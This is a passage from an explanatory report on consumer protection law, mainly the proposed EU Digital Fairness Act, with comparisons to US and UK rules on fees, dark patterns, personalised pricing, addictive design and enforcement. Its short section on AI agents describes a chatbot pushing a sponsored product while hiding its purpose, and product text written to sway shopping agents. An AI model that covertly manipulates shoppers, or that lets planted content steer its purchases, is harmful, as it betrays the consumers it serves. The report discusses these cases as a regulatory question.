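The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 25. The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive practices in general. A 2010 law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, also requires online subscription sellers to state their terms clearly, get informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC tried to go further with a "click to cancel" rule that required sellers to make canceling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required step when writing it.

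Another FTC rule, in effect since May 2025, requires sellers to include mandatory fees in the advertised price, but only for live-event tickets and short-term lodging. It would have stopped StubHub from waiting until checkout to show its fee, but it doesn't cover the $9 handling fee on the jacket.

Since November 2025, New York has required many businesses that personalise prices to print a notice beside them: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Ana, who paid $110 for the coat that Ben got for $90, would learn from the notice that her price was personalised, but not that it was higher than Ben's. EU law has required a similar notice since 2022.

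Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act is stricter about fees, because sellers of almost anything must include compulsory charges in the first price they show. The Act took effect in April 2025, according to *The consumer law revolution continues in the EU* (2025), by the British law firm Lewis Silkin. The Competition and Markets Authority can now rule that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, where it previously had to go to court. The Act also contains rules on subscription reminders and easy cancellation, but the government did not bring those into force with the rest. The Act does not specifically ban personalised pricing.

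### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The Digital Fairness Act is a proposal and is not yet binding. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can both amend it. If they pass it, companies would have 12 months to comply after it enters into force.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation. Each country has to write a directive into its own law, which has produced 27 versions, while a regulation applies directly across the EU. The Commission also needs directly applicable rules before it can enforce consumer law itself, as it hopes to do in large cross-border cases.

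Article 10 would forbid traders from running online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Its blacklist of ten designs includes false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). A regulator would not have to show that a blacklisted design misled anyone. The Commission could also add designs to the list without the full legislative process.

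Under Article 11, influencers would have to label each paid post "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", and the brands that pay them would have to make sure they do. Making brands responsible could reduce the large share of paid posts that carry no label, because a brand is easier to find and fine than thousands of influencers.

Article 14 would require games to show the real-money value of items priced in in-game currency. A hat that costs 600 gems would be labeled $6, as in the earlier example, though a player who can only buy gems in packs of 500 would still have to pay $10. In-game currencies would be turned off for children until a parent approved them. Stanciuc reports that the proposal would also ban paid loot boxes, which contain random prizes, for under-18s and let adults disable them.

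Free trials could no longer turn into paid subscriptions unless the customer actively agreed, and customers would be able to cancel online in a few clicks. Requiring agreement would help people who keep putting off an unpleasant cancellation, because the trial would end if they did nothing.

The limits on personalisation are much narrower. Article 12 would ban profiling-based advertising if the trader is reasonably certain that the person is a minor, or if the advertising uses specially protected data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission, in its own impact assessment, had preferred a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't include one. Article 13 would ban personalised prices only where they are likely to cause harm and the trader is reasonably certain that the customer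 is a minor or vulnerable.

The proposal would do more about the man's checkout than about the clip that led him there. Its blacklist would ban the false stock warning and the pre-ticked spray. But a record that he lingers on videos of friends late in the evening is probably not specially protected data, so Article 12 would not stop the platform from using it to choose an advertisement. A regulator could still argue that the feed was manipulative under Article 10, or unfair under the Act's general rules, but would have to prove it.

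### Who counts as vulnerable?

Much could depend on whether the law regards the man as vulnerable. The 2005 directive refers to mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity. Article 5(3) of the proposal would add any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recent bereavement might qualify, but several lonely evenings probably would not.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that loneliness, exhaustion or money worries can change how a person responds to commercial pressure, and that companies observe these weaknesses and adapt to them. On that view, a test based on how serious someone's circumstances are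 measures the wrong thing, because companies can use software to profit from even a mild weakness at the right moment.

The technology industry objects to the same clause for the opposite reason. In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, a statement for the trade association CCIA Europe, Peters (2026) warns that companies might have to monitor people's behaviour and process sensitive information to find out who is vulnerable. Articles 12 and 13 partly address this, since both say that traders need not process extra data to find out. But a shop that avoids learning about its customers' circumstances can't be reasonably certain that any of them is vulnerable, so the ban on harmful personalised prices would rarely apply to it.

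A simpler rule would forbid particular uses of data for all customers, such as raising a price because software predicts that the shopper is too tired to compare offers. Regulators would then examine what the pricing system does and would not have to classify the shopper.

### AI agents

The proposal also contains rules on AI agents that act on people's behalf, but Sibony and colleagues say it remains to be examined whether these rules would protect consumers well. Article 10 was evidently written with people looking at screens in mind. A chatbot that pushes a sponsored jacket while hiding its purpose fits the wording reasonably well, because it may manipulate the person it is talking to. A product description written to sway a shopping agent is a harder case, because the shopper never sees it and each sentence may be true, yet the shopper pays more. A rule that protects only the consumer's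 own judgement would miss this, so the provisions on agents would also have to cover attempts to influence the software.

### Should compulsive features start switched off?

Article 17 covers autoplay, endless scrolling, "streaks" that reward daily use, and some interactions with AI. Companies would have to let adults switch such features off. The Commission considered having them off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected this option partly because it could disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

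Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, gave another reason. She accepted that these features can harm adults but said many adults like them, for example streaks that keep them exercising or learning a language (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). The off switch would have to be very visible. A separate proposal, the Kids Act, would ban the features for children.

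Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, replies that people can enjoy a service without wanting the company to keep testing how to hold their attention, and that an off switch leaves them to defend themselves against carefully tested designs. Two members of the European Parliament also object. Katarina Barley wants the features off by default. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens, expects another "stupid cookie banner" and says that technology companies had asked for exactly this approach.

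The better default depends partly on how many people want each setting. Suppose 60 of 100 adults would prefer autoplay off, the other 40 would prefer it on, and only one in ten people changes a setting they don't want. If autoplay starts on, six people turn it off and 54 are left with the wrong setting. If it starts off, four turn it on and 36 are left with the wrong setting. But if only 30 of the 100 would prefer it off, starting it on leaves 27 people with the wrong setting and starting it off leaves 63.

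Nobody knows what proportion of people in the EU want addictive design features to be opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal cites the European Commission's consultation, in which 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in to such features. That figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, and the Commission's *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act factual summary report* (2025) warns that the responses do not represent the EU's population.

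The choice of default should also depend on how much harm each mistake does, not just on how many people would choose each setting. People who miss autoplay notice as soon as an episode ends and can press a button, but those who lose an hour to it may not connect the lost hour with a setting. This favours having autoplay and endless scrolling off by default, even if somewhat fewer than half of adults would choose that. The argument is weaker for exercise streaks, since a person who never sees a streak may never find out that it would have helped. The law could set different defaults for different features.

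A default also changes companies' incentives. They gain by hiding the switch if a feature starts on, and by repeatedly asking people to turn it on if it starts off. The blacklist would forbid repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, which makes starting with the feature off more practical than it would be without the ban.

### Is a new law necessary?

Peters argues that the Digital Services Act, consumer law and data protection law already cover dark patterns, addictive design and personalised advertising, and that authorities should enforce those rules before adding 40 new articles. Apple, Google and TikTok argued much the same in the consultation, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. This argument has some support, since about a week before the proposal the Commission criticised TikTok's recommender system as harmful under the existing rules.

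But the objection doesn't account for the exceptions in Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which leave most ordinary shops outside it. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that the Act's scope and enforcement are insufficient against harmful design. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that consumer law often prohibits these practices already. However, regulators have had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments, which a blacklist would spare them.

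In the CCIA Europe statement, Alexandre Roure, the association's head of policy, objects that a ban on repeatedly asking people to reconsider might also cover reminders to turn on two-step login or check a security warning. Lawmakers could easily solve most of this problem by exempting messages that protect the user and earn the company nothing.

BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, supports the Act as a way to give people back control over the time and money they spend online (*EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, published the day before the proposal). Sibony and colleagues are more critical of the drafting. They call the Act's title a misnomer because the Act would also govern unfair practices in physical shops. They also want the Commission to be able to update the whole blacklist, including the part on offline selling, because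 the current draft would let it quickly ban a new trick on a gym's website but not at the front desk.

### Do companies obey?

Some online shops still use designs that the law bans. In a check published in January 2023, the European Commission and national authorities looked for three kinds of dark pattern on 399 online shops. They found at least one on 148 sites. False countdown timers appeared on 42, more than 15 years after the EU agreed to ban them. BEUC cites an earlier Commission study that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of popular websites and apps, but that study used a wider definition and included some legal designs.

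Cookie banners show how companies can undermine a law that relies on offering people a choice. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) examined 680 consent pop-ups on popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal requirements drawn from European law. In their small field experiment, removing the refusal button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. A company could hide the Article 17 off switch in the same way, though the proposal also forbids interface designs that undermine its rules.

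Enforcement against individual companies has had clearer results. After pressure from the Commission, Amazon agreed in 2022 to let Europeans cancel Prime in two clicks. In the United States, cancelling took at least six clicks across four pages, according to the FTC's later complaint. Amazon settled that case in September 2025, about three years after the European agreement, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to make cancellation easy.

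Smaller cases can also produce refunds. In 2024 Wowcher, a British deals website, promised the Competition and Markets Authority it would change its countdown timers, and credited over £4 million to customers who had joined a paid scheme through a pre-ticked box.

Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, the European Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but only in cases it handles itself under a companion proposal to reform enforcement. National authorities' maximum fines would be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

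A high maximum fine deters companies only if they expect to be caught. Suppose a company with €10 billion in turnover earns €50 million a year from an illegal design and keeps it for five years. The largest possible fine is €600 million. If the company has a 5% chance of paying it, the expected cost is €30 million, far less than the €250 million the design earns. Leaving aside refunds and damage to the company's reputation, the design would become unprofitable only if that chance exceeded about 42%. In *Digitalregeln*, Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) likewise approve of the proposal only if it is enforced consistently.

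### Do the rules leave people better off?

A seller can obey a rule without its customers benefiting. Germany's tighter rules for influencers led to more labels, but also to more sponsored posts. To measure a benefit, researchers need to compare outcomes for people covered by a rule with outcomes for similar people who were not.

The best example is an American credit card law of 2009, which limited late fees and made banks get customers' consent before charging them for going over their credit limit. It also required bills to show the monthly payment that would clear the debt in three years. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015) used data on 160 million accounts to compare consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law did not cover. They estimate that the fee restrictions saved consumers $11.9 billion a year, with the largest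 savings going to people with poor credit scores. They found no sign that banks made up for the lost fees by raising interest rates or lending less. The repayment notice slightly increased the share of people paying the suggested amount but did not change total repayments.

In this case, limiting what banks could charge worked far better than giving customers more information. This result may not fully apply to online shopping, because "manipulative" design is harder to define and record than a bank fee, and a company barred from using one design can try another.

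Changing a default can fail too. From 2010, American banks needed customers' consent before charging overdraft fees on everyday debit card payments. The legal scholar Lauren Willis (2013) argues in *When Nudges Fail* that banks undermined the rule by marketing overdrafts heavily and making it very easy to agree, and that many of the people who overdrew most often signed up. Fees for going over a credit card limit almost vanished under a similar consent rule, possibly because the law also restricted the size of those fees, which gave banks less reason to push for consent. A default therefore seems less likely to hold when the company has a lot to gain from overturning it, as a platform that sells advertising would if autoplay were off by default.

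### What is in the €13.7 billion?

The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers each year, or about €30 for each person in the EU. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that the total combines money with the value of lost time. This could include money spent on unwanted subscriptions and extras, and hours spent trying to cancel. The value analysts put on an hour can therefore greatly change the total. For instance, if 200 million people each lost three hours a year, that time would add €6 billion at €10 an hour, or €3 billion at €5.

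An earlier Commission estimate, reported in Lewis Silkin's *European Commission publishes long-awaited Digital Fitness Check* (2024), put the cost of harmful online practices at €7.9 billion a year or more. The new estimate of the harm that the law could prevent can be higher because the earlier figure was only a lower limit, but the difference shows how uncertain the total is. A joint industry letter from DIGITALEUROPE (2026) and others says that the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board found the evidence for the Act insufficiently robust. The letter cites the board's opinion on the 2024 Fitness Check, so the criticism predates the new estimate.

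Some of the €13.7 billion would also come from sellers. When customers get out of an unwanted €10 subscription, they gain €10 and the company loses most of it. That may be fair, but it doesn't make the EU as a whole €10 richer. Saving a customer an hour of pointless clicking does make the EU better off, because it takes nothing useful from anyone else.

The Commission estimates that the Act would cost companies €678 million a year, according to *Digitale Fairness* (Seyfferth, 2026). Consumers would therefore gain more than companies spend on compliance even if the Act prevented only a twentieth of the harm the Commission expects. This is a fairly strong argument for the proposal, but it depends on companies changing their designs, and the false timers that authorities found in 2023 were already illegal.
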